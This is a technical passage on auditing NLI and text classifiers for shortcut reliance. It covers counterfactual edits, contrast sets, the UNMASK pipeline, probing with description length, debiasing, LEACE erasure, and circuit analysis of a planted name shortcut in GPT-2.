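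The choice of challenge sets also matters, because some give largely redundant results. Liu and colleagues compared the scores of ten models, each trained three times, across their challenge sets. HANS scores correlated most strongly with scores on pairs with misleading words and on pairs with premise and hypothesis swapped. If an audit already includes HANS, adding those two sets will probably reveal less than adding a test of negation or length.

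## Measuring reliance by editing the input

Examples that conflict with a shortcut can be harder than examples that align with it for unrelated reasons, so the accuracy gap between the two groups does not reliably measure how much a model relies on the shortcut. An auditor can avoid this problem by comparing the model's outputs on a sentence pair and an edited copy of it. A counterfactual edit removes or adds the suspected shortcut without changing the correct label. If the edit changes nothing else, any change in the model's output must come from the shortcut.

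Take the premise "The street is empty" and the hypothesis "Nobody is on the street". The pair is an entailment, but "nobody" suggests contradiction. Changing the hypothesis to "The street is deserted" removes the word and keeps the label. If the model's probability for contradiction falls from 60% to 15%, the paired change is −45 points. In general, for an example $x_j$ with a cue that suggests the label $y_s$, and an edited version $x'_j$ without the cue,

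$$\Delta p_j = p(y_s \mid x'_j) - p(y_s \mid x_j).$$

The average over many examples, $\overline{\Delta p}$, is negative if the model relies on the cue. Even this short edit changes more than the cue, since it also raises the share of hypothesis words found in the premise from three in five to three in four.

### Why groups can look alike when predictions change

A model that ignores a cue should give the same output whatever the cue's value. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write this condition as $f(x(z)) = f(x(z'))$, where $x(z)$ is the version of the input with the cue set to $z$. Comparing groups of examples tests only a consequence of this condition. For data like SNLI, where writers produced text to fit a given label, the consequence is that examples with the same correct label get the same distribution of outputs with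 and without the cue.

A model can meet this weaker requirement and still depend on the cue. Suppose adding "not" raises the probability of contradiction from 40% to 60% on half of the examples and lowers it from 60% to 40% on the other half. The probabilities then have the same distribution with and without "not", although the word changed every prediction. The average change, $\overline{\Delta p}$, is also zero, so an auditor should look at the individual changes as well.

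A model's results can also differ between examples with and without a cue when the model ignores the cue. If annotators in a hurry wrote shorter hypotheses and used more negation, comparing negated hypotheses with the others would mix the effect of negation with that of length. Adding or removing negation in the same hypothesis keeps its length roughly constant.

### Probabilities and log-odds

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive how large the paired change should be. They consider two labels and assume that the shortcut is independent of the core feature given the label, and that the model has learned the true probabilities in the training data. The model's log-odds then consist of a part that depends only on the core feature and a constant for the shortcut's value $s$:

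$$\lambda(s) = \ln\frac{P(s \mid \text{label } 1)}{P(s \mid \text{label } 0)}.$$

Editing the shortcut from $s'$ to $s$ changes the log-odds by $\lambda(s) - \lambda(s')$ on every example. If a cue is either present or absent, adding it changes the log-odds by the logarithm of the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label with the cue divided by the odds without it. Negation words in MNLI hypotheses have an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction, so removing one should lower the log-odds of contradiction by $\ln 2.86 = 1.05$. This would reduce a predicted probability of 95% to 87%.

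The same shift in log-odds can correspond to very different shifts in probability. In the earlier example with two shortcuts, the core feature had weight 1, the first shortcut 4 and the second 2. Suppose all three point to the correct label, and an edit makes the second shortcut point the other way.

| Model | Log-odds, before → after the edit | Probability of the correct label (%) | Change in probability (points) |
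|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7 → 3 | 99.9 → 95.3 | −4.7 |
| First shortcut removed | 3 → −1 | 95.3 → 26.9 | −68.4 |

The log-odds fall by 4 in both rows because training did not change the second shortcut's weight, but judged by probabilities, reliance on that shortcut seems to increase almost fifteenfold after debiasing. Measuring both log-odds and probabilities would help show whether debiasing strengthens a second shortcut or only stops another one from hiding it, which the planted-shortcut experiments of Ravichander and colleagues left open. Real networks combine features less neatly than this, so a constant shift is an approximation.

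### Contrast sets and other hand-written edits

Edits can also keep the shortcut while changing the correct label. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that dataset creators write such edits for some of their test examples. A contrast set is a group of small variations on one example, usually with a different label. In a task about arguments for and against a claim, for instance, changing "worn" to "banned" in "Should uniforms be worn at school" reverses the label.

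Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets on which a model gets every example right. If an edit leaves a shortcut unchanged, a model that relies on that shortcut gives both members of the pair the same answer, so it can score 50% on individual examples but 0% on consistency. Errors unrelated to the shortcut also lower consistency. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every example right in 66% of sets of four.

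Gardner and colleagues estimate that one person can write 1,000 good examples for a contrast set in about a week. They advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the examples, because the set would then reflect that model's peculiarities. They point out that contrast sets can expose a failure but cannot confirm that a model does the task correctly, since nobody can write every variation.

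Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs so that each of the other two labels applied in turn. Three other workers checked each pair, and the team discarded about 9% of the data. Models trained on all of SNLI had the following accuracies.

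| Model | Original pairs (%) | Edited premises (%) | Edited hypotheses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| Hypothesis-only network | 69.0 | 15.4 | 53.2 |

The hypothesis-only network scores far below chance on edited premises because it doesn't receive the premise as input, so its answer stays the same after the edit. If that answer was right for the original pair, it is wrong for both edited versions, and if it was wrong, it is right for exactly one of them. The network's accuracy on the original pairs is 69.0%, so its expected accuracy on the edited pairs is $(1 - 0.690)/2 = 15.5\%$.

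BERT's 36-point drop could reflect reliance on the hypothesis, the difficulty of the new premises, or both. Some of these premises require careful reading. For example, one changes a cycling competition to a competition "for people above 7 ft", which makes the hypothesis "A tall person on a bike" an entailment. A wrong answer is evidence of reliance on the hypothesis mainly when it repeats the label that was correct for the original premise, so an auditor should count those errors separately.

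Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether the edited sentences had a recognisable style. BERT distinguished edited NLI pairs from original ones with an accuracy of 64.8% for premises and 69.7% for hypotheses, close to the 66.7% expected from always choosing the more common kind. On film reviews, its accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same test is useful for edits from any source, because a detectable style could affect the model's predictions.

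### Templates and language models as editors

Templates and fixed rules give the most control, because every pair differs in exactly the intended words. Matton and colleagues used a rule to add one of three sentences to a mathematics solution, saying that the user thinks the solution is correct, thinks it is incorrect, or is unsure. Rules work less well for negation or word overlap in NLI, because removing the cue without changing the label usually requires rephrasing the sentence.

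Language models can do the rephrasing. In a second task, Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six language models to predict whether the person in a biography was an attorney or a paralegal. Gender predicted the occupation 95% of the time in the training data, and they reversed this link in the test data. The models ranked the test biographies with a score of 0.271, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then had Claude Opus change the person's gender in each biography and averaged each model's predictions for the male and female versions. This raised the score to 0.913, close to the 0.938 of models trained on balanced data. The edits must therefore have removed most of the shortcut's effect and kept most of the information about occupation.

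A language model may also make changes it wasn't asked to make. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added spelling mistakes to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that it no longer began with one. In one review, GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, and a reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The 2-point difference therefore can't be attributed to the opening vowel alone.

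Their solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turns the rewritten review back into one that begins with a vowel, and the comparison uses the two rewritten versions, both with correct spelling. Both scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero, as it should be. For an NLI cue, the estimate would be

$$\delta_j = p(y_s \mid x''_j) - p(y_s \mid x'_j),$$

where $x'_j$ has the cue removed and $x''_j$ has it put back. A positive value means that the cue raises the probability of its label. Reber and colleagues prove that the average is unbiased if the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score independently of the cue. The second condition is more plausible for log-odds than for probabilities, which cannot rise above 100%.

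### From 625 patterns to ten

*UNMASK*, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, describes an audit that starts without a list of shortcuts and ends with debiased models. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on MNLI, chosen so that they could check their results against Wu and colleagues' earlier study of which shortcuts each model uses.

GPT-4o read 5,000 MNLI training pairs in batches of 40, without the labels, and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch. It wrote each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for a sentence pair. This code could then count the pattern in the data, check whether an edit had removed it, and sort training examples into groups for debiasing.

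| Step | Patterns left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o proposes patterns | 625 |
| Remove duplicate descriptions | 395 |
| Check and repair the code | 301 |
| Merge similar patterns that match mostly the same examples | 172 |
| Test the link with each label and keep the top ten | 10 |
| Confirm use by BERT | 9 |
| Confirm use by RoBERTa | 6 |

To pass the statistical test, a pattern had to have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and a significant association with a label, first on 70% of the examples and then on the other 30%. Ravuru and Srivastava ranked the patterns that passed by a score that gave equal weight to the odds ratio, the share of the label's examples with the pattern, and the share of the pattern's examples with the label. They set the cutoff at ten and did not use edits to test whether the models also use lower-ranked patterns.

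All ten patterns passed the error-rate screening, so the pipeline edited examples of each. GPT-4o rewrote each pair to remove the pattern, and code checked that it was gone. A different language model, Qwen3-32B, then labelled the new pair without being given the intended label. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. A pattern counted as used if removing it lowered the probability of its label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a paired t-test p-value below 0.01. The edits and label checks cost about $7 in total, whereas Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents per edit and 15 cents per check.

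### The patterns that BERT and RoBERTa use

The table describes each pattern by what its code detects. The changes are averages over three training runs, apparently of BERT.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change (points) | Edited pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words over half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | Yes | Yes |
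| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | Yes | No |
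| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | Yes | No |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | No | No |

The ten patterns amount to about three shortcuts. Three of the patterns are versions of word overlap, one is length, and the other six concern negation or words such as "always". The pipeline found the best-known MNLI shortcuts without being given them in advance, but the count of nine confirmed patterns makes BERT's shortcuts look more varied than they are.

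RoBERTa appears to use fewer combinations of negation with other words. The evidence is clearest for "there", "was", "is" or "are" followed by "no" or "none". For this pattern, 78 edits left RoBERTa's probability for contradiction almost unchanged on average.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, was not confirmed for either model. *UNMASK* presents it as an example of a strong correlation that a model does not exploit, but there is little evidence either that the correlation is strong or that the model doesn't exploit it. The reported percentages imply that the odds ratio comes from about six validation pairs, five of them contradictions. BERT's average change of −7.4 points is larger than for two patterns it does use, but failed the test with only 27 edited pairs, so it remains unclear whether BERT uses the pattern.

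Edits often removed several patterns at once, so the rows of the table are not independent. In one original hypothesis, "neither" Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style. GPT-4o's edit of this pair removed four of the ten patterns, and the change in probability could count towards all four. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each figure as an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. This limit holds only if the patterns removed together favour the same label, because otherwise their effects partly cancel. An auditor can separate the effects of two patterns by writing one version without the first, one without the second and one without either. If the two act independently, their separate effects on the log-odds add up to the effect of removing both.

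### What else the edits changed

A graduate-level reviewer read 50 of the accepted NLI edits and judged that the original label was still correct for 45. In the other five, the new wording softened the meaning, for example from "never" to "rarely", and moved the pair towards neutral. If a tenth of all edits changed the correct label, a perfect model's probability for the old label would fall by up to 10 points on average, which is as large as most of the changes in the table. But the five cases were borderline and pass on a lenient reading, so the actual error is probably much smaller.

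The edit to the Nepal example has the opposite problem. In the new hypothesis, the temples "cannot" use the pagoda form because the style is "unknown". The code finds no negation word because "cannot" isn't on its list, but the sentence is still negative. If BERT responds to negation in general, the measured change is too small. The list also omits "nobody", the strongest single-word cue in SNLI.

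Removing word overlap requires much larger changes. The first pattern in the table includes every shared word, even "the" and "is", so about three quarters of the pairs have it. To remove it, GPT-4o has to edit the pair until the sentences share at most two words. This pattern had the largest measured effect, but a model that recognizes few synonyms would also predict entailment with less confidence after so much rewording, even if it did not use overlap as a shortcut.

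Pairs whose label conflicts with the pattern would help to distinguish these explanations. If overlap had misled the model on these pairs, removing it should make the model more accurate, whereas harder wording alone should not. Ravuru and Srivastava say in their main text that they sampled from all pairs with a pattern, but in an appendix they say that they used only pairs with the label the pattern suggests. If the appendix is right, every drop in the table is a drop in the probability of the correct answer. The original pairs also came from the training data, so the models had already seen them with their labels, but had not seen the edited versions.

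A control edit that rewords the pair but keeps the pattern would measure these side effects, as would rewriting twice. Some evidence suggests that they are not large everywhere. RoBERTa hardly reacted to the 78 edits mentioned above. In film reviews, the pipeline tested 13 patterns made of sentiment words and confirmed none for BERT, with an average change of less than one point. However, one edit changes a much smaller share of a long review than of an NLI pair.

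### Whether a simpler search would do

Ravuru and Srivastava compared their ten patterns with three simpler lists: the ten words with the highest PMI, similar words that also passed the statistical test, and patterns from GPT-4o chosen without that test. They used each list to debias BERT with product of experts.

| Source of the patterns | HANS, overall (%) | HANS, conflicting lexical-overlap cases (%) |
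|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BERT) | 52.4 | 9.5 |
| PMI | 60.5 | 40.1 |
| PMI and statistical test | 60.5 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4o without the test | 60.5 | 39.9 |
| Full pipeline | 63.8 | 54.3 |

Each simpler list was tested with one training run, while the full pipeline's scores are averages over three runs that differed widely. The full pipeline scored 50.9% in the run that apparently used the same seed as the simpler lists' runs, so the advantage there is about 11 points. The PMI list produced about two thirds of the full pipeline's gain on these cases, even though a list of single words cannot describe overlap between two sentences. A better HANS score is therefore weak evidence that a search has found the overlap shortcut.

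On a dataset of toxic comments, the ranking of the lists depended on the debiasing method. The full pipeline's list gave the best worst-group accuracy with last-layer retraining (71.8%, compared with 68.2% for the next best list), but with product of experts it scored 66.0%, below the PMI list's 69.3%. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search, without the editing stage, on RewardBench 2, a set of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. The search found correlations with answer length, formatting and apologetic refusals.

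### What remained after debiasing

The researchers then used the nine confirmed patterns to debias BERT and measured the paired changes again. Last-layer retraining keeps the network fixed and trains only a new final classifier. For each pattern, they formed six groups of training examples, one for each label with and without the pattern, and took the same number of examples from each. One variant adds random training examples to these groups, and another retrains the whole network on them. They did not use the edited pairs for debiasing.

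| Debiasing of BERT | Reduction in average paired change (%) | Worst-group accuracy on MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | 62.3 ± 6.3 | 37.9 |
| With random training examples added | 60.2 ± 4.7 | – |
| With the whole network retrained | 61.9 ± 5.9 | 68.6 |
| Product of experts | 51.7 ± 22.8 | 71.3 |

All four versions still relied substantially on the shortcuts. Before debiasing, the average change for the nine confirmed patterns was about 10 points, so a 62% reduction leaves nearly 4 points and a 52% reduction leaves nearly 5. Both exceed the 3-point threshold that *UNMASK* uses to decide that a model relies on a pattern. The results for product of experts varied too much over three runs (a standard deviation of 22.8 points) to show that it removes less than the other methods.

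Retraining only the last layer reduced measured reliance the most, but it also lowered BERT's accuracy on the worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word, from 62.1% (54 of 87) to 37.9% (33 of 87). Overall MNLI accuracy fell by 3.4 points, and the HANS score did not improve.

A smaller paired change can mean that the model has become less responsive to everything in the input. A classifier that gave each label a probability of one third on every input would have a paired change of zero for every shortcut, but it would be useless. The retrained last layer may have lost some of its response to the core feature as well as to the shortcuts. Label-changing edits, like those of Kaushik and colleagues, can test this. Debiasing has worked as intended if the model's predictions change less than before when a negation word is removed, but just as much as before when an edit really changes the meaning.

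Retraining can also reverse a shortcut. In one run of a version of last-layer retraining that pushes small weights to zero, the weights of four patterns changed sign and BERT's MNLI accuracy fell to 51.5%, compared with 79.7% in the run where none changed sign. The absolute size of the paired change can shrink even when the shortcut has reversed, so an audit should also report the sign.

Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the edits only for the confirmed patterns, which the debiasing targeted, so the figures for residual reliance cannot show whether the model substituted another shortcut. A pattern with little effect on ordinary BERT might have a larger one after debiasing, as the second shortcut did in the two-shortcut example. A stricter test would leave one family of patterns out of the debiasing, such as everything to do with negation, and measure its effect before and after. Leaving out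 a single pattern would not be enough, because the other negation patterns cover many of the same examples.

Even this test would miss some shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that a line of code cannot express a topic or a writing style, so their pipeline never proposes either as a shortcut. Attestation depends on what the model already treats as true, so it is not a property of the text. If someone thinks of such a shortcut, they can still test for it by editing the input, as McKenna and colleagues did by replacing names.

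## Looking for shortcuts in internal representations

Testing a model on edited inputs shows how its answers respond to a shortcut, but not how the model produces those answers. A debiased model may have stopped computing the shortcut, or it may still compute it and then ignore or counteract the result. To tell these cases apart, researchers examine the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The most direct study of debiased NLI models found that debiasing usually makes the targeted shortcut easier to extract from the representations, even though the model's answers depend on it less.

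### Probes and description length

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal representations. To test whether BERT represents word overlap, an auditor runs sentence pairs through the model and saves the vector its final layer uses to predict a label. Keeping BERT's weights fixed, the auditor trains the probe to predict from that vector alone whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. If the probe does well on new pairs, the vector contains information about overlap.

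The probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how clearly the vector encodes that information, because a probe can also score well by memorising. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to predict each word's part of speech. They compared this with a control task in which every word had a fixed random tag, which a probe could learn only by memorising. On the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%).

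Their alternative measures how much effort the probe needs. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. The minimum description length is the smallest number of bits that the sender needs to transmit the labels. One way to estimate it is the online code, which divides the $n$ examples into successive blocks $B_1, B_2, \dots, B_S$. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits for each label, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat:

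$$L_{\text{online}} = |B_1|\,\log_2 K + \sum_{m=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j \in B_m} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_m(y_j \mid x_j)}.$$

Here $|B_1|$ is the number of examples in the first block, $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the representation and label of example $j$, and $q_m$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before $B_m$. A label takes few bits to encode if the probe gave it a high probability, so the total is small when the probe predicts well after training on little data. In the ELMo experiment, the real tags took 173,000 bits and the random ones 302,000, even though the probe was more accurate on the random tags.

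Compression is the length without a probe divided by the length with one, $C = n\log_2 K / L_{\text{online}}$. A value of 1 means the probe learned nothing useful. In the following invented example, probes use two models' representations of 1,000 sentence pairs to predict a yes-or-no property of each pair.

| Labels sent | Examples used to train the probe | Model A, bits per label | Model A, total bits | Model B, bits per label | Model B, total bits |
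|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.6 | 120 | 0.4 | 80 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.3 | 180 | 0.2 | 120 |
| All | – | – | 480 | – | 360 |

Compression is 1,000/480 = 2.1 for model A and 1,000/360 = 2.8 for model B. Probes trained on all 1,000 examples might be equally accurate for both models, but the property is easier to extract from B. Another method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Voita and Titov found that the two methods agree. Researchers still use the measure, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

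### Debiasing can make a shortcut easier to extract

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) applied this measure to BERT models trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, a dataset of claims that a model checks against evidence. They debiased the models with product of experts, confidence regularization and debiased focal loss, which weights each example by $(1-b_y)^\gamma$. The bias models used hand-picked features, took only the hypothesis or claim as input, were trained on a small sample of the training data, or were TinyBERT models. They trained each combination five times.

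They trained linear probes to detect three yes-or-no properties: whether the hypothesis contains one of 27 negative words, whether all its words occur in the premise, and whether it is a subsequence of the premise. For each property, they used every example that had it and an equal number that did not, so that a common property would not look easier to extract than a rare one. The training sets ranged from 4,438 examples for subsequences in SNLI to 126,232 for negative words in MNLI.

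The next table gives the main MNLI results, with accuracy on the matching non-entailment cases in HANS.

| BERT model (bias model in brackets) | Overlap, compression | Overlap, HANS (%) | Subsequence, compression | Subsequence, HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts (TinyBERT) | 3.6 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
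| Product of experts (overlap features) | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Confidence regularization (small sample) | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| Debiased focal loss (overlap features) | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| Debiased focal loss (TinyBERT) | 4.8 | 75.3 | 4.6 | 45.9 |

Ordinary training on MNLI made both properties easier to extract than they were after pretraining. Every debiasing method made them even easier to extract and raised accuracy on HANS.

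The compression values are probably all too high by a factor of about 1.44. The probe on the model with random weights predicted overlap correctly 59.7% of the time. With two equally common labels, a probe with that accuracy needs at least 0.81 bits per label, so its compression cannot exceed 1.24, but the reported value is 1.4. Such an error would occur if the length without a probe were measured in bits and the length with one in natural logarithms, since $1/\ln 2 = 1.44$. A constant factor doesn't affect comparisons between models, so it doesn't change the main finding.

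Results for the other datasets were less uniform. The last column gives the correlation, across the debiased models, between compression and improvement on a test set where the shortcut fails or is less useful.

| Property and dataset | Ordinary, compression | Debiased, compression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, SNLI | 3.5 | 4.4–5.2 | 0.76 |
| Negation, MNLI | 2.4 | 2.6–2.9 | −0.26 |
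| Negation, FEVER | 3.0 | 3.0–3.3 | 0.29 |
| Overlap, SNLI | 4.6 | 4.1–5.8 | 0.75 |
| Overlap, MNLI | 3.2 | 3.6–4.9 | 0.36 |
| Subsequence, SNLI | 5.4 | 4.4–6.7 | 0.67 |
| Subsequence, MNLI | 3.2 | 3.9–4.7 | 0.63 |

On SNLI, confidence regularization and one version of debiased focal loss made overlap harder to extract and still improved accuracy on HANS. Debiasing therefore often, but not always, makes shortcuts easier to extract. Mendelson and Belinkov also conclude that the better a method debiases the predictions, the easier the shortcut is to extract. Six of the seven correlations are in that direction, but each is based on only six to eight models, and none is significant on its own at the 5% level.

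Varying only the strength of debiasing within one method gives better evidence. Mendelson and Belinkov raised $\gamma$ in debiased focal loss from 1 to 4 on MNLI. A higher $\gamma$ gives less weight to examples whose correct label the bias model predicts with high confidence. As $\gamma$ rose, overlap and subsequences became easier to extract from the model's representations.

They also checked whether debiased models retain more information of every kind. Average compression rose on each of nine standard probing tasks, such as identifying a verb's tense, but usually by less than 8%. Compression for overlap on MNLI rose by 13% to 53%, so a general increase explains at most a small part of the effect.

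### Three explanations

One explanation is that debiasing acts mainly on the output, so the representation still contains the shortcut but the final layer gives it less weight. Last-layer retraining shows that this can happen. In the *UNMASK* experiments, it reduced the average response to edited shortcuts without changing the vectors that the final layer receives, so a probe on those vectors would have given the same result before and after debiasing. This explanation accounts for why a shortcut might remain in the representation, but not for why it would become easier to extract.

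Another possibility is that the model needs to detect the shortcut to discount it. For instance, product of experts with an overconfident bias model trains the main model to use the shortcut in reverse. A model might also learn to examine word order more closely when the two sentences share all their words.

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) found evidence for this kind of dependence in an ordinary BERT model trained on MNLI. In *The Heuristic Core*, they searched for smaller networks inside the model by removing attention heads, the components that move information between words. With half of the heads removed, networks found using different random seeds stayed within about three points of the full model on MNLI but differed greatly on HANS. On one type of sentence with "if", their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. With 70% of the heads removed, the networks still scored 74% to 76% on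 MNLI but followed the overlap heuristics almost completely.

Nine heads appeared in all of these networks, and four of the nine mainly connected words that occur in both sentences. Removing three of the nine lowered the full model's accuracy on the HANS cases where overlap misleads. If these heads only carried the overlap shortcut, removing them should have raised that accuracy.

| Test | Full model (%) | Three heads removed (%) |
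|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.3 | 80.4 |
| Subject and object swapped | 86.7 | 3.6 |
| Misleading prepositional phrase | 73.5 | 11.1 |
| Clause after "if" | 33.0 | 20.1 |
| Clause after a verb such as "believed" | 33.4 | 4.7 |

The parts of BERT that counteract the overlap shortcut appear to depend on the same heads as the shortcut. This makes sense because detecting that two people have swapped roles requires matching their names across the sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues did not study debiased models, though, so their result makes this explanation of Mendelson and Belinkov's finding plausible but doesn't confirm it.

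It's also possible that the probe detects information the model doesn't use. The word "nobody" changes what a sentence means, so even a perfect classifier would have to represent it, and a probe could find it. Mendelson and Belinkov acknowledge that greater extractability isn't necessarily bad. Their probes measure only whether a property is encoded, not whether the model relies on it.

### Erasing the shortcut

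A researcher can test whether a model uses the information a probe detects by removing that information and checking whether the model's answers change. Amnesic probing does this by training a linear probe, removing the direction in the representation that the probe relies on, and repeating these steps until no linear probe can recover the information. The altered representation then passes through the rest of the model. If erasing overlap hardly changes a debiased model's answers, the model was probably not using overlap in linear form at that layer, although it might still use a nonlinear encoding.

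LEACE, a method from 2023, erases a property from a model's representations in one calculation. For a yes-or-no property, it makes the smallest change that gives examples with and without the property the same average representation. A linear probe then can't predict the property any better than by always guessing the same answer.

Even this minimal change can affect the core feature if that feature is correlated with the shortcut. Suppose a representation has one coordinate $c$ for meaning (+1 for entailment, −1 for non-entailment) and another, $s$, for overlap (+1 for high, −1 for low). If the labels are equally common and overlap matches the correct label 80% of the time, $c$ averages +0.6 when overlap is high and −0.6 when it is low. LEACE removes $s$ and replaces $c$ with $c - 0.6s$.

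| Correct label | Overlap | Meaning coordinate before | Meaning coordinate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | High | +1 | +0.4 |
| Entailment | Low | +1 | +1.6 |
| Non-entailment | High | −1 | −1.6 |
| Non-entailment | Low | −1 | −0.4 |

All four signs are still correct, but the evidence for entailment is now weak when overlap is high. If the representation is noisy, the model would start to reject true entailments with high overlap and make fewer errors on non-entailments with high overlap.

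*UNMASK* reports a similar pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to debias ordinary models by erasing the patterns their edits had confirmed. BERT's MNLI accuracy fell about 15 points from 84.6%. The table below shows other results, averaged over three runs. The entailment column is calculated from the other HANS scores.

| Model | SNLI (%) | HANS, entailment (%) | HANS, non-entailment (%) | HANS, overall (%) |
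|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 80.1 | 99.4 | 5.4 | 52.4 |
| BERT, erased | 62.6 | 74.6 | 40.1 | 57.3 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 84.3 | 98.5 | 50.5 | 74.5 |
| RoBERTa, erased | 82.3 | 70.7 | 72.4 | 71.6 |

(The paper itself gives entailment accuracies of 72.2% for BERT and 59.0% for RoBERTa after erasure, which are lower than its other scores imply.)

If the ordinary models' "entailment" answers were randomly switched until their accuracy on entailments matched that of the erased models, their accuracy on non-entailments would rise to about 29% for BERT and 64% for RoBERTa. The erased models scored 8 to 11 points higher than that, so erasure probably weakened the overlap shortcut. The scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 26 points for BERT on subsequence cases.

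The 15-point loss on MNLI is harder to interpret. BERT may have been using the erased shortcuts to get those examples right, or erasure may have damaged its representation of meaning. A test on film reviews shows how large such damage can be. Ravuru and Srivastava erased eight patterns made of sentiment words, such as "superb" and "worst", although tests with edited inputs had found no sign that BERT relied on any of them. Accuracy still fell from 92.1% to 72.2% in the single run they report, while the seven other debiasing methods left it within half a point of the original. Sentiment words carry the meaning this task tests, so erasing them removed much of the core feature.

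A drop in accuracy after erasure therefore doesn't prove that a model relied on a shortcut. A common control is to erase the same number of random directions, but these usually carry less information about the label than a shortcut does, so the control may underestimate the damage. An auditor can also retrain the final layer after erasure. If accuracy recovers, the core feature is still in the representation, and the old final layer couldn't use the altered vectors. Ravuru and Srivastava erased shortcuts only from ordinary models, so their results don't show whether debiased models use the information that Mendelson and Belinkov found with probes.

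### What pruning masks reveal

Meissner and colleagues debias BERT with a pruning mask that sets some of its weights to zero. The mask removed more weights from the early layers than from the later ones, and more from the attention components than from the other parts of each layer. They suggest that BERT may encode shortcuts in the early layers and attention components.

Meissner and colleagues offer another explanation, that the last layers are so specific to the task that pruning them would reduce accuracy more. The plot shows only one debiasing mask and none from the control run without debiasing, so the pattern could be typical of pruning in general. It need not conflict with the drop in HANS performance that Bhaskar and colleagues caused by removing three early attention heads, because Meissner and colleagues removed individual weights, which they chose with a debiasing loss. The heads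 could therefore keep matching words while other parts of their behavior changed.

### Tracing a shortcut through the network

Researchers use circuit analysis to look for the components that carry information from an input feature to a model's answer. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, applied it to a shortcut they had planted in film reviews. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify reviews as positive or negative. About 0.3% of the training reviews contained one of two actors' names, one always paired with a positive label and the other with a negative label. Adding the name associated with the wrong label to a test review lowered accuracy by 33 points on average.

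To find the components responsible for the shortcut, researchers ran the model on a review with the planted name and again with a random name, then copied one component's internal values from one run into the other. A component matters if this changes the answer. This method identified the first layer's feed-forward network, which processes each word separately, and a few attention heads in the last two layers, which attend to the name and push the answer towards its label.

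On positive reviews, the "negative" actor's name caused a 19.5-point loss. Copying the values along this route into positive reviews with a random name reproduced 11.0 points of that loss. On negative reviews, the name caused a 16.6-point gain, and copying the values reproduced 11.4 points of it. The circuit therefore accounts for more than half of the shortcut's effect in both cases.

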